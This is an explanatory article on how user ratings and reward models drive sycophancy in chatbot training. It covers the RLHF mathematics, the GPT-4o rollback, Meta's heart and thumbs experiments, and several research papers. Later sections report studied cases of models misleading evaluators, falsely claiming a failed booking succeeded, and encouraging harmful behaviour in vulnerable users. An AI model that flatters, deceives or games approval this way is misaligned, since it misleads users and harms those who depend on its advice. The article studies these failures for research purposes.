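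Some people want encouragement. In *I had nobody to turn to* (2026), a study of LGBTQ+ people's use of chatbots for health and relationship advice, some participants complained of "pandering", while others valued validation, often because they had no comparable support from people. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found the same division in online discussions, where some users described affirmation as emotional support during difficult times and others feared it would reinforce harmful thoughts and bad decisions.

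Satisfaction is a legitimate goal when a conversation is meant to comfort the user. If a sympathetic reply raises ratings on the question "Did you feel supported?", that effect is not a bias. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) distinguishes between aligning with a user's factual claims, judgments and feelings. "It makes sense that you're hurt" acknowledges a feeling, while "You were right to stop speaking to her" endorses a judgment. A chatbot can say the first without the second, but a single thumbs-up doesn't show which of them pleased the user.

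Even an honest rating of support reflects only the rater's own experience. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, a reply that satisfied the rater could hurt the friend or relative who didn't get an apology, and that person never rated the chatbot.

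## How a biased rating becomes a training target

Some rating biases cancel out when developers fit a reward model and use it to train a chatbot, while others shape what the chatbot learns to produce.

### Fitting a reward model to ratings

A reward model gives an answer a score, called the reward. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a common way to build such a model, which is to add a layer to an existing language model. The layer turns the language model's internal representation of the text into a score. Developers then adjust the network until its rewards fit people's ratings.

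With scores from 1 to 5, the simplest method is to minimise the squared difference between the reward and the score. If three raters give an answer 3, 4 and 5, the best-fitting reward is 4.

With thumbs, the model predicts the probability of a thumbs-up from the reward r:

P(thumbs-up) = 1 / (1 + e^(−r))

A reward of 0 means a 50% chance of a thumbs-up, and a reward of 2 means 88%. Fitting minimises the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the rater's click. If the model predicts an 88% chance of a thumbs-up, the cross-entropy is 0.13 if the rater clicks thumbs-up and 2.13 if the rater clicks thumbs-down, so confident mistakes produce a large cross-entropy.

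*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* used this method with heart reactions. Its training data had a million examples, each labeled 1 if the user added a heart and 0 otherwise. Hearts are rare, so the developers added copies of the examples with hearts until those made up 10% of the data. A 0 doesn't mean the user disliked the answer, since most satisfied users don't react either.

With comparisons, the usual method is the Bradley–Terry model:

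P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If 73% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, the best-fitting rewards differ by 1. Rewards of 1 and 0 fit as well as 101 and 100, because comparisons determine only the difference between rewards.

All three methods train the model to predict what raters do. If 60% of raters prefer the wrong answer about warfarin, an accurate reward model will give that answer the higher reward.

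### Training the chatbot with a penalty for change

Developers usually don't maximise the reward alone, because the chatbot could drift towards strange text that happens to score well. They maximise

average reward − L × KL(new model, starting model)

The KL divergence measures how much the new model differs from the starting one. It is the average, over the new model's answers, of log(new probability / starting probability), and it is zero if the two models are identical. L is the strength of the penalty, so a smaller L allows more change.

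The best possible solution has a simple form:

new probability = starting probability × e^(reward / L) / Z

Z is the average of e^(reward / L) over the starting model's answers to the question, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives a short proof. Solving the formula for the reward and substituting the result into the objective shows that any candidate model achieves

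L × log Z − L × KL(candidate, solution)

The first term is the same for every candidate. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the candidate equals the solution, so no other model does as well. Real training only approximates this solution.

In the invented warfarin example, the confident, wrong answer received a rating of 4.0 and the hesitant, correct one 3.5. Suppose the starting model gives each answer half the time, and the reward equals the rating. Training multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by e^(0.5/L). With L = 1, the odds rise from 1 to 1.65, and the chatbot gives the wrong answer 62% of the time. With the same ratings but weaker restraint, L = 0.25, the odds rise to 7.4, and the chatbot gives the wrong answer 88% of the time.

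### Why a feature with no reward can still change

The same formula shows what happens to features such as style and correctness if the reward is a weighted sum of these features and they follow a normal distribution across the starting model's answers.

Take one feature, x, with an average of 0, a variance of σ² and a weight of w. Its starting density is proportional to e^(−x²/2σ²), and training multiplies this by e^(wx/L). Adding the exponents and completing the square gives

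−x²/(2σ²) + wx/L = −(x − σ²w/L)²/(2σ²) + a constant

This is another normal curve with the same variance, but its average has moved from 0 to σ²w/L. The same algebra with several features gives the general result:

change in average features = Σw / L

- Σ is the covariance matrix of the features in the starting model's answers. Its diagonal contains each feature's variance, and its other entries show how strongly each pair of features varies together.
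- w is the list of weights that the reward model gives to the features.
- L is the strength of the penalty.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) uses this result to study corrections to reward models. *Iterative Tilting for Diffusion Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives a more general version that also covers quadratic rewards.

The change in one feature equals its covariance with each feature times that feature's weight, summed over all features and divided by L. A feature with zero weight therefore still changes if it covaries with one that has a nonzero weight.

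This example uses invented numbers and describes each answer by three features. Checkable quality is everything good about an answer that raters can see, and hidden correctness is whether it is right in ways they can't check. Confident style is irrelevant to quality, but raters like it. Each feature has a variance of 1. Confident style and hidden correctness have a correlation of −0.3, and the other pairs are uncorrelated. True quality is the sum of checkable quality and hidden correctness.

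| | Weight in the reward | Change with L = 1 | Change with L = 0.25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Checkable quality | 1 | +1.0 | +4.0 |
| Hidden correctness | 0 | −0.15 | −0.6 |
| Confident style | 0.5 | +0.5 | +2.0 |
| Predicted rating | | +1.25 | +5.0 |
| True quality | | +0.85 | +3.4 |

With L = 1, the change in hidden correctness is −0.3 × 0.5 = −0.15. The predicted rating rises by 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25, while true quality rises by 1 − 0.15 = 0.85.

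The fall in hidden correctness depends entirely on the assumed correlation of −0.3 between confidence and hidden correctness. With no correlation, hidden correctness would stay the same, and with a correlation of +0.3 it would rise by 0.15. Answers that show care might also be more accurate in ways raters can't check, and a correlation of only 0.15 between checkable quality and hidden correctness would prevent the fall. Hidden correctness would also hold steady if raters noticed hidden errors often enough to give it a weight of 0.15.

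Training on these ratings still raises true quality on average. But people whose questions depend on something they can't check get worse answers that sound better. The training would do more harm than good if the correctness they can't check mattered about seven times as much as the quality they can, as it might for a question about drug interactions.

In this example, the gain in true quality is 68% of the gain in predicted rating, whatever the value of L. In practice, that percentage may fall as training gets stronger. A shift of four standard deviations produces answers unlike almost anything the raters saw, so the reward model's training data contain little evidence of how people would rate them.

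### Which biases survive training

If generous raters raise every reward by the same amount, the chatbot's probabilities don't change, because e^(reward / L) and Z are multiplied by the same factor. The amount can even differ between questions, because the chatbot only chooses between answers to the same question. If raters tend to agree that all answers about pharmacology "were accurate", this acquiescence cancels out too. But it doesn't cancel out if an obscure answer gets more automatic agreement than a clear answer to the same question.

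Compression of the rating scale does not cancel out in training. Lamparth and colleagues point out that multiplying every reward by a constant has the same effect as dividing L by that constant. If raters use only half as much of the scale, the rewards shrink by half and training becomes weaker, as if L had doubled. The developer can compensate by halving L, but this also doubles the effect of any errors in the reward model's weights. If each click is still as noisy as before, the developer needs four times as many ratings to restore the original ratio of error to weight.

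When a ceiling effect gives many answers the top rating, accidental differences in the data may decide which of them the reward model scores higher. The chatbot can still learn to avoid bad answers, because the ratings still separate those from good ones.

Halo effects from style remain as positive weights, like the 0.5 for confident style. Even a small weight can matter if the penalty is weak. If L were 0.05, a feature with a variance of 1 and a weight of 0.1 would move by two standard deviations.

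Agreement bias also survives, but the answers it favours depend on the user. A reward model's input includes the question as well as the answer, so it can learn to give higher scores to answers that match the opinion the user has expressed. Training on those scores can then produce a chatbot that defends a policy to its supporters and criticises it to its opponents.

Correctness that raters can't check gets no direct pressure. It rises or falls only with the features that raters do reward.

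### Approval rates that differ between kinds of request

Users rate answers to some kinds of request more generously than others. These differences cancel out when the chatbot trains, but they can still bias the reward model when developers fit it to thumbs ratings. The fitting pools ratings from all kinds of request, so the model may score answers higher for a feature that is merely common in generously rated conversations.

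Suppose a company collects 1,000 ratings of role-play and 1,000 of factual answers. Users approve 90% of the role-play and 60% of the factual answers, and emojis make no difference within either group. But 80% of the role-play answers contain emojis, compared with 10% of the factual ones:

| | With emojis | Without emojis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Role-play | 720 of 800 approved | 180 of 200 approved |
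| Factual | 60 of 100 approved | 540 of 900 approved |
| Total | 780 of 900 (87%) | 720 of 1,100 (65%) |

A reward model that recognised the kind of request perfectly could learn that emojis don't matter. A less accurate one might attribute the higher approval to emojis, and training would then add them to factual answers. *CharacterFlywheel*, which describes a commercial chatbot, looked for such misleading features by comparing length, formatting and emoji use in high-scoring and low-scoring answers. It also checked whether each stage of training changed these features.

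*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) studies similar confounding in a public dataset. The type of request and the user's objective always go together in this dataset, so it's impossible to tell from the data which of them explains a preference. The researchers created versions in which the link was weaker or absent, then tested reward models on requests with unexpected objectives.

Comparing two answers to the same request avoids the problem, because the kind of request doesn't vary. If developers have scores or thumbs for several answers to each request, they can subtract the request's average rating from each one. Skipping this step can make a correction look successful when it isn't. Lamparth and colleagues re-examined a published method for removing length bias. Across all requests, the method reduced the average size of the correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to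 0.037. But among answers to the same request, all four newer reward models they tested ended up favouring shorter answers, and three had a stronger length bias than before.

### When training amplifies sycophancy

The worked example assumes a linear reward and normally distributed features. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove results that need neither assumption. Their first theorem applies to any bounded measure of behaviour, such as a 1 for each answer that endorses a user's false belief and a 0 for each answer that doesn't:

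change in average behaviour = covariance of behaviour and e^(reward / L) / Z

The covariance is across the starting model's answers. For a yes-or-no behaviour, this becomes

change = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where p is the share of the starting model's answers that endorse the false belief, and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(reward / L) among answers that endorse it and answers that correct it. Sycophancy increases on a question exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀.

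The size of the increase also depends on the starting model. Suppose every endorsement has a reward 0.5 higher than every correction:

| Endorsements before training | After training with L = 1 | After training with L = 0.25 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 62% | 88% |
| 30% | 41% | 76% |
| 1% | 1.6% | 6.9% |

Another theorem covers weak training, where the direction of the change depends only on whether endorsements or corrections have the higher average reward. A similar theorem covers best-of-N selection, in which the chatbot writes N answers and delivers the one with the highest reward. As N grows, the direction depends increasingly on whether endorsements or corrections are more common among the answers with the very highest rewards.

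Two more theorems relate the reward to the raters' preferences. If the Bradley–Terry model describes those preferences exactly, the gap in average reward between endorsements and corrections equals the log-odds that raters prefer the endorsement, averaged over every pair of one endorsement and one correction. If the model fits imperfectly, endorsements still get a higher average reward as long as the raters' bias is large enough compared with the error. Collecting ratings from both sides of a political debate doesn't remove this bias, since raters on each side may reward agreement with the user.

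Little amplification occurs if the starting model almost always corrects a false belief whatever the user says, because p(1 − p) is then close to zero. Amplification also does not occur if corrections earn higher rewards both on average and at the top of the range.

Weak training can also reduce sycophancy when most endorsements usually beat corrections but a few almost always lose. Suppose 90% of endorsements beat corrections 60% of the time, and the other 10% are so absurd that they win only 1% of the time. Raters prefer the endorsement in 54% of comparisons, but the average log-odds are slightly negative (−0.09), so very weak training would make endorsements rarer. This reverses at L = 1, where training would mostly eliminate the absurd endorsements and favour the plausible ones, raising endorsements from 50% of answers to 57%.

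Shapira and colleagues tested the theory on factual questions in which a user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the chatbot with "Are you sure?" For each question, a language model wrote 64 answers when instructed to support the user and 64 when instructed to be accurate. Public reward models trained on human comparisons then scored the answers. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the answers written to support the user received a higher average reward.

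The gap between the reward model's scores for agreement and correction predicted how best-of-N selection would affect sycophancy in a different language model. Choosing from more answers increased sycophancy where the reward model scored agreement higher, and reduced it where correction scored higher. The same ratings can therefore make a chatbot more truthful on some questions and more sycophantic on others.

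The 30% to 40% figure may partly reflect style, because answers written to support a user could also sound warmer or more certain. The reward models were fairly small, and larger commercial ones might behave differently. The theorems assume unlimited rating data and perfect optimisation.

The researchers also conjecture, but do not test, that ratings produce more sycophancy when they come from the person who asked the question. Someone who holds a false belief may put it in the question and then reward an answer that shares it, whereas an independent rater may not hold the belief. Thumbs ratings come from the person who asked, so if the conjecture is right, they are more likely to encourage sycophancy than paid annotators' ratings.

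### Biases in recent reward models

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five public reward models, including several near the top of a standard leaderboard. To check for length bias, they used mathematics questions, each with a short correct answer, a long correct one and an incorrect one. An older model favoured long answers. Several newer models, which developers had trained on data chosen to prevent this, had the opposite bias and sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a long correct one.

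All five models also penalised expressions of uncertainty. When "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" was added to correct answers, the models preferred them to incorrect ones 22.6% less often on average. When both answers were wrong, the models favoured the one that expressed no doubt, so training on these rewards would discourage a chatbot from hedging even when it should.

To measure sycophancy, the researchers used only questions that a reward model answered correctly on its own, then added a user's wrong suggestion. The models switched to the wrong suggestion on 24% to 63% of these questions. They also showed weaker preferences for answers in certain positions in a list and for the writing styles of particular language models.

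These tests don't show how much of each bias came from human raters. The length results suggest that developers' corrections can introduce new biases.

### Correcting the reward

Fein and colleagues tried to remove biases from inside the reward model. For uncertainty, they compared the model's internal activity (a long list of numbers) on hedged and direct versions of the same answers. They used the average difference to find a direction associated with hedging, then subtracted the part of the activity that lies along it. Corrections of this kind greatly reduced length and uncertainty biases and, in some models, position bias. Average accuracy on a general test fell by less than one percentage point, from 70.1% to 69.3% for the length correction.

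The method didn't work for sycophancy. Reducing the models' agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced their agreement with correct ones or did other damage. The researchers think the reward models represent agreement with the user in much the same way as useful signs of quality, so subtracting one removes part of the other.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of any answer that endorses a false belief. The smallest penalty that prevents amplification is L × log(m₁ / m₀), or zero if corrections already have the advantage. In the example above, where every endorsement has a reward 0.5 higher, the penalty is 0.5. They prove that this penalty produces the model closest to the result of uncorrected training among all models that are no more sycophantic than the starting model. The method requires software that reliably detects both agreement and false beliefs,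 which is hardest on the questions that raters can't check either.

Removing one bias can strengthen another. Suppose the reward model in the worked example also gave length a weight of 0.5, and longer answers tended to sound less confident, with a correlation of −0.3. With L = 1, the reward for length would lower confident style by 0.15. Setting the length weight to zero would therefore raise confident style by 0.15.

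Lamparth and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained a small language model with a penalty on length. As the penalty increased, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens (words or parts of words), as intended. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty caused neither change. Multiple-choice accuracy stayed the same, so a developer who checked only that and answer length would have thought the correction had worked.

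Researchers have proved that no test on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a correction that worked from one that shifted the bias elsewhere or reduced true quality, even if the test includes the true quality of every answer. So developers have to examine what the chatbot writes after training and measure features other than the one they corrected. The researchers surveyed 30 published works on reducing such biases, and none reported enough evidence to rule out these failures.

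*Selective Tie Learning* (2026) corrects the data instead, by training on pairs of equally good answers. If one answer in a tied pair is much more confident than the other, the tie is evidence that confidence deserves no reward. The method selects the ties that should most reduce the model's reliance on irrelevant features. To correct a halo effect, though, the ties would have to come from people who had checked the facts, because ordinary raters would prefer the confident answer.

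### Rewards with visible weights and fixed signs

Another approach limits what the reward model can learn. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), Gaebler, Isley and colleagues build a reward from a rubric, a list of separate behaviours such as overstating certainty or giving overly harsh feedback. They derived 329 items from Anthropic's published principles for its Claude models and used 89 in their experiments. A language model scores each answer on every item, and the reward is a weighted sum of these scores.

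The researchers estimated the weights from language models' rankings of answers, not from human ratings. The models were instructed to follow the principles, which discourage sycophancy, but sycophancy still received a positive weight for Gemma 3, one of the three models. An ordinary reward model would have hidden this preference among millions of parameters, but here the researchers could see the weight and change it. Penalising sycophancy made the trained models' assessments of poems, mathematical solutions and arguments depend much less on whether the user claimed to like the work.

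Another version fixed the signs of the weights, so that desirable behaviours couldn't have negative weights and undesirable ones couldn't have positive weights. The rankings could then determine how much each behaviour mattered, but not whether it raised or lowered the score. This version gave similar results in the experiments. In the worked example, this rule would stop the reward model from giving confident style a positive weight, and hidden correctness would no longer fall.

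A rubric can also block a bias if none of its items express it. In a test with job recommendations, Gaebler and colleagues altered some of the preference data to favour gender stereotypes. Chatbots trained with ordinary reward models gave more stereotyped answers as the amount of altered data increased, and the effect spread to film recommendations. Chatbots trained with the rubric changed little, with or without fixed signs. The rubric could measure whether an answer treated men and women differently, but not which of them it favoured, so the reward model had no direct way to learn the stereotype.

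Giving accuracy a large positive weight in a rubric helps only if the model scoring the answers can recognise errors. Training with the rubric may also unexpectedly change behaviours it leaves out, when they are correlated with behaviours it rewards. The experiments trained on the best answers from a fixed collection, so they don't show how well the rubric would work if a chatbot kept generating new answers to raise its score.

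## What happened when models were trained on ratings

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users. The company had added thumbs ratings to the rewards it used in training.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new model praised people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, the company could see something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

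OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short statement published that week, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a longer statement on May 2, it explained that the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, along with changes involving memory and more recent training data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. This is plausible given the optimisation formula in the previous section, because adding a reward changes the balance between the weights even if the old weights stay the same.

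Before the release, some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. Their instructions did not mention sycophancy, and none of the tests required for release measured it. OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in an A/B test, which randomly assigns people to the old or new version, seemed to like it. OpenAI released the model because of the positive signals from users.

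The A/B test was a poor check on this change because thumbs ratings were among the things it measured. A model that had learned to win approval by flattering people could pass the test the same way.

Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much the thumbs ratings contributed to the sycophancy. The company changed several things at once, published no measurements, and said only that user feedback had "likely" amplified the problem. It had also seen cases in which ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse. To isolate the effect of the ratings, OpenAI would have to train two versions of the model that differed only in whether the reward included them.

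OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also planned an optional early testing phase, and said it would give more weight to testers' impressions and to users' long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction should reveal flattery that people eventually tire of, but not bad advice that they never recognise as bad.

### Heart reactions as a reward

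Meta ran the kind of comparison missing from OpenAI's account, using heart reactions instead of thumbs. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* describes three versions of the Meta AI chatbot that differed only in how much weight training gave to predicted hearts. The weights on helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3) stayed the same. Meta randomly assigned users to the three versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

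| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Predicted helpfulness | Answers containing "bye" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

Hearts are rare, so a 28% increase means about 1,280 per million answers instead of 1,000. Meta calculated a range of about 1% to 19% for the smaller increase. That range is probably too narrow, because Meta treated every prompt as independent although one user can send many.

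People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one. The chatbot trained on these hearts learned to say goodbye, and the version that gave them the largest weight sometimes did so turn after turn while the user was still typing. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

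Otherwise, the main change was in tone. Answers became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their length hardly changed. The rate of hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, where people may want warmth. But the reward model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from non-factual ones, so the extra hearts don't show that the answers became more accurate.

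The fall in helpfulness doesn't establish that users found the third version 16% less useful. The helpfulness scores came from a second reward model, which Meta had trained on annotators' comparisons, so the fall shows only that a chatbot trained to score well on one reward model scored lower on the other.

### Good predictors, poor targets

Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none trained directly to earn hearts, the heart predictor's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts that Meta then saw in A/B tests. Training on the score did raise the real rate of hearts, as predicted. But hearts became a weaker sign of good service, since users probably gave some of the new hearts for farewells.

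*CharacterFlywheel*, Meta's account of 15 versions of a chatbot for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, reports a similar problem with thumbs. The developers trained a model to predict whether an answer would get a thumbs-up. Its predictions correlated highly with the main reward model, which had learned from annotators' comparisons, and the two gave similar results when comparing versions. The developers still judged predicted thumbs unfit for direct use as a reward, for four reasons:

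- The predictor favours a wordy answer over a clarifying question, which users often leave unrated.
- It favours flattery, because users tend to click while saying goodbye.
- It can score well by recognising the type of conversation, because approval rates differ between types.
- It can give an answer a high score because the user was already happy in earlier turns.

The developers settled on using predicted thumbs-up only to help rank answers. The chatbot writes several answers to a prompt, the reward models rank them, and the best answer becomes a training example if its score is high enough. This limits the damage from a biased score, because it can only affect which answers are selected from those that existing models have already written.

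Version 12 of the same chatbot failed for a different reason. A reward model trained on conversations from ordinary users scored version 12's answers higher than its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. But engagement depth, the amount of use among people who used the chatbot at all, fell by 2.9% in a week-long A/B test. Another reward model, trained on conversations from internal testing, scored the new answers higher only 43.7% of the time. The developers concluded that training had led the chatbot to produce answers that the first reward model could not score reliably.

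Thumbs ratings didn't cause that failure, because the reward models involved had learned from comparisons, but it made the developers more cautious about using thumbs as a reward. They now treat any win rate above 65% as a warning. The next three versions had positive results again. Engagement is an imperfect measure of quality, since people can spend more time with a chatbot that is worse for them.

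The developers also found that a chatbot's style can change during training even when the reward doesn't favor the change. They removed all emojis from the text before the reward model scored it, so emojis could not raise the score. The chatbot's average still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 emojis over 120 training steps, apparently because it was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversations.

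### Wrong answers that convinced evaluators

Both Meta studies measured how users reacted. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether people could still tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones after the model was trained. The models, which were small for their time, either answered two-choice questions about long stories and argued for their choice, or wrote programs.

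For the stories, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on public votes from Chatbot Arena and the other on people's evaluations of similar arguments. For programs, they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests, to imitate evaluators who write only a few simple tests. They then recruited 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per answer, and 10 engineering and computer science students, who had ten minutes per program. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know which model had produced each answer or program.

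| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stories, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Stories, evaluations of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved, if at all. Evaluators tried at least as hard after training as before. They used the full three minutes on stories in both cases, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model. After training, the models' invented evidence was more convincing and their arguments for wrong answers were more consistent. Their faulty programs were harder to read and more often passed the evaluators' own tests.

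In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll described serious flaws in the code behind these results. The software had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what was left. The reward models were never given the stories. The chatbot usually could not find the right answer, and the reward model could not recognise one, so persuasiveness was the main thing training could improve.

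Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the full stories, a newer model and a few other changes, using the reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes. Accuracy rose from 49%, about chance, to 72%. When they kept the newer model but went back to the shortened stories, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement seems to have come from using the full stories.

Only one of the three setups was corrected, and the human evaluation was not repeated, so nobody knows whether the remaining wrong answers would have fooled people more often than before. About a third of the programming problems had also been cut off, but the programming experiment hasn't been rerun.

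The finding that the original evaluators approved more wrong answers still stands. After the re-examination, it no longer supports the claim that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading, but it does illustrate what training can do when the reward can't depend on correctness. A person who asks about warfarin and clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down seconds later is in roughly the reward model's position, though the comparison is only partial because the chatbot usually does have the relevant knowledge. Chandna and colleagues still accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that training on user feedback has already had this effect in deployed products.

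### Training on a few vulnerable users

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings come from the person in the conversation, so a chatbot can learn to treat people differently according to what each will reward. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using language models to play the users and supply the ratings. They repeatedly retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, on its best-rated and worst-rated conversations.

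In one setting, a user asked the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted the error. After training, the chatbot often claimed that the booking had succeeded or tried to talk the user out of the trip.

In another setting, which resembled therapy, the researchers made just 2% of users reward encouragement of harmful behaviour, such as drug use, while the other 98% rewarded sound advice. The chatbot learned to encourage the 2% and kept giving everyone else sound advice. At first, users' background descriptions hinted at who was gullible, but the result held without those hints. Averages would barely reveal such behaviour, and standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model.

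Two obvious remedies had limited success. Mixing in safety examples had little effect, even when they made up to 75% of the training data. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the data worked better in some settings, but in the booking task it replaced lies with subtler attempts to discourage the user from booking.

The researchers chose settings in which they expected bad behavior and instructed simulated users to reward it. The study therefore shows what models can learn if such users exist, but does not estimate how many there are or how often they rate answers. The main experiments used ratings as the only reward, whereas OpenAI and Meta combined ratings with other rewards. Larger models of the time, with up to 27 billion parameters, behaved similarly.

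### Ratings given after simulated consequences

If immediate ratings reward false hope, one remedy is to let raters see the outcome before they rate. Since real outcomes are hard to collect, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) simulated them in *RLHS*. In their main setting, a chatbot advised a shopper on three products whose features only the chatbot could see. A language model played the shopper and chose a product. Depending on the kind of training, it gave feedback either right after the conversation or after learning how the purchase had turned out.

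The simulated outcome depends on the product and the shopper's choice, not on what the chatbot claimed. A chatbot can raise an immediate rating by falsely saying that a television has 8K resolution, but the claim doesn't improve a rating given after the shopper finds out. The researchers argue that this holds even if the simulation makes errors, as long as they are unrelated to the chatbot's answer.

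They then recruited 200 people to shop with a chatbot trained one way or the other. Participants rated it from 1 to 5 after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers learned whether the product met their requirement.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after outcomes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
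| Average value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returned products | 64% | 23% |

The value of a decision was −1 for an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product. On average, people advised by the first chatbot did worse than if they had bought nothing. Their immediate ratings were still as high as the other group's, so a company that looked only at those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the second chatbot.

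The participants did not try the original, untrained chatbot, so the human results compare two kinds of training and can't show how much harm immediate feedback did. The simulations suggest it did some, because the value of shoppers' decisions fell steadily as training on immediate feedback continued. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that, in a marketplace task, more than 80% of answers received the top rating of 5 after RLHF, but empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and technically true but misleading statements all became more common.

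Shopping also suits the method unusually well. It is easy to simulate whether a television has 8K resolution, and the answer is immediate. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of cause and effect would need more elaborate simulations. Advice about a marriage or a career would be far harder to simulate, and a simulation that shared the chatbot's misconceptions could reward the same mistakes.

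### How far human judgments favour agreement

The simulated experiments assume that raters reward bad answers. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) checked how often people do so in three datasets of comparisons. A language model graded how strongly each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. Its judgments of whether agreement was inappropriate matched people's about 92% of the time.

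The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one. Ties in agreeableness count for neither side.

| Dataset | Who judged | All comparisons | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | People who wrote the prompts | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
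| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

People favoured agreement only modestly overall, and often where the user was right. The researchers conclude that this weakens the simple explanation of sycophancy, that human feedback teaches models to flatter because people generally prefer flattery. In Community Alignment, annotators showed almost no preference for agreement and slightly favoured the less agreeable answer when a moral claim was invalid. How a company recruits and instructs its raters may therefore matter a good deal.

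The 23.4-point figure for Chatbot Arena is the exception. It is relevant to thumbs-up ratings because Chatbot Arena's voters judge answers to their own prompts, as people do when they click a thumb. The figure fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that ratings from the person who asked produce more sycophancy. But it is one cell in a large table, and across all comparisons the preference for agreement was smaller in Chatbot Arena than among HH-RLHF's crowdworkers.

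None of the datasets contains thumbs ratings, and the researchers did not train a model on any of them, so the gaps don't measure how sycophantic chatbots trained on these datasets would be.

The study also found sources of sycophancy that involve no human ratings. The researchers had a language model write scoring guides for 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy, and trained a small model on scores from a judge that followed them. Some of the guides rewarded agreement, though the language model had not been asked to include this. The guide for social harmony included an instruction to reward answers that avoid contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". Guides that emphasised a value led to inappropriate agreement in 39.9% of answers, compared with 36.9% for guides that emphasised its opposite. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and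 values chosen at random moved the rate in both directions.

Personal information had a larger effect, even without training. Placing a short profile of the user before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of seven percentage points across 14 models, with at least a slight increase in each. A company whose chatbot flatters people therefore can't assume that the ratings are the cause.

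### Improvements from user feedback

Feedback from users has also made models better. OpenAI used reports of false answers to improve GPT-4's accuracy, though those reports were more specific than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In *CharacterFlywheel*, seven of the eight versions that Meta released to the public increased engagement. Annotators' comparisons were the main reward, so the gains can't be credited to thumbs ratings, but predicted thumbs-up ratings helped select training examples.

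Reward models seem able to learn what people like even when ratings are sparse, inconsistent or limited to yes or no. *CharacterFlywheel* compared reward models trained on one annotator's verdict per pair with others trained only on pairs where three annotators agreed. Both reached about 71% accuracy on the agreed cases, up from 67% without this training. In a test on public data, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* found that a reward model trained on separate yes-or-no labels was only about 3% less accurate than one trained on paired comparisons.

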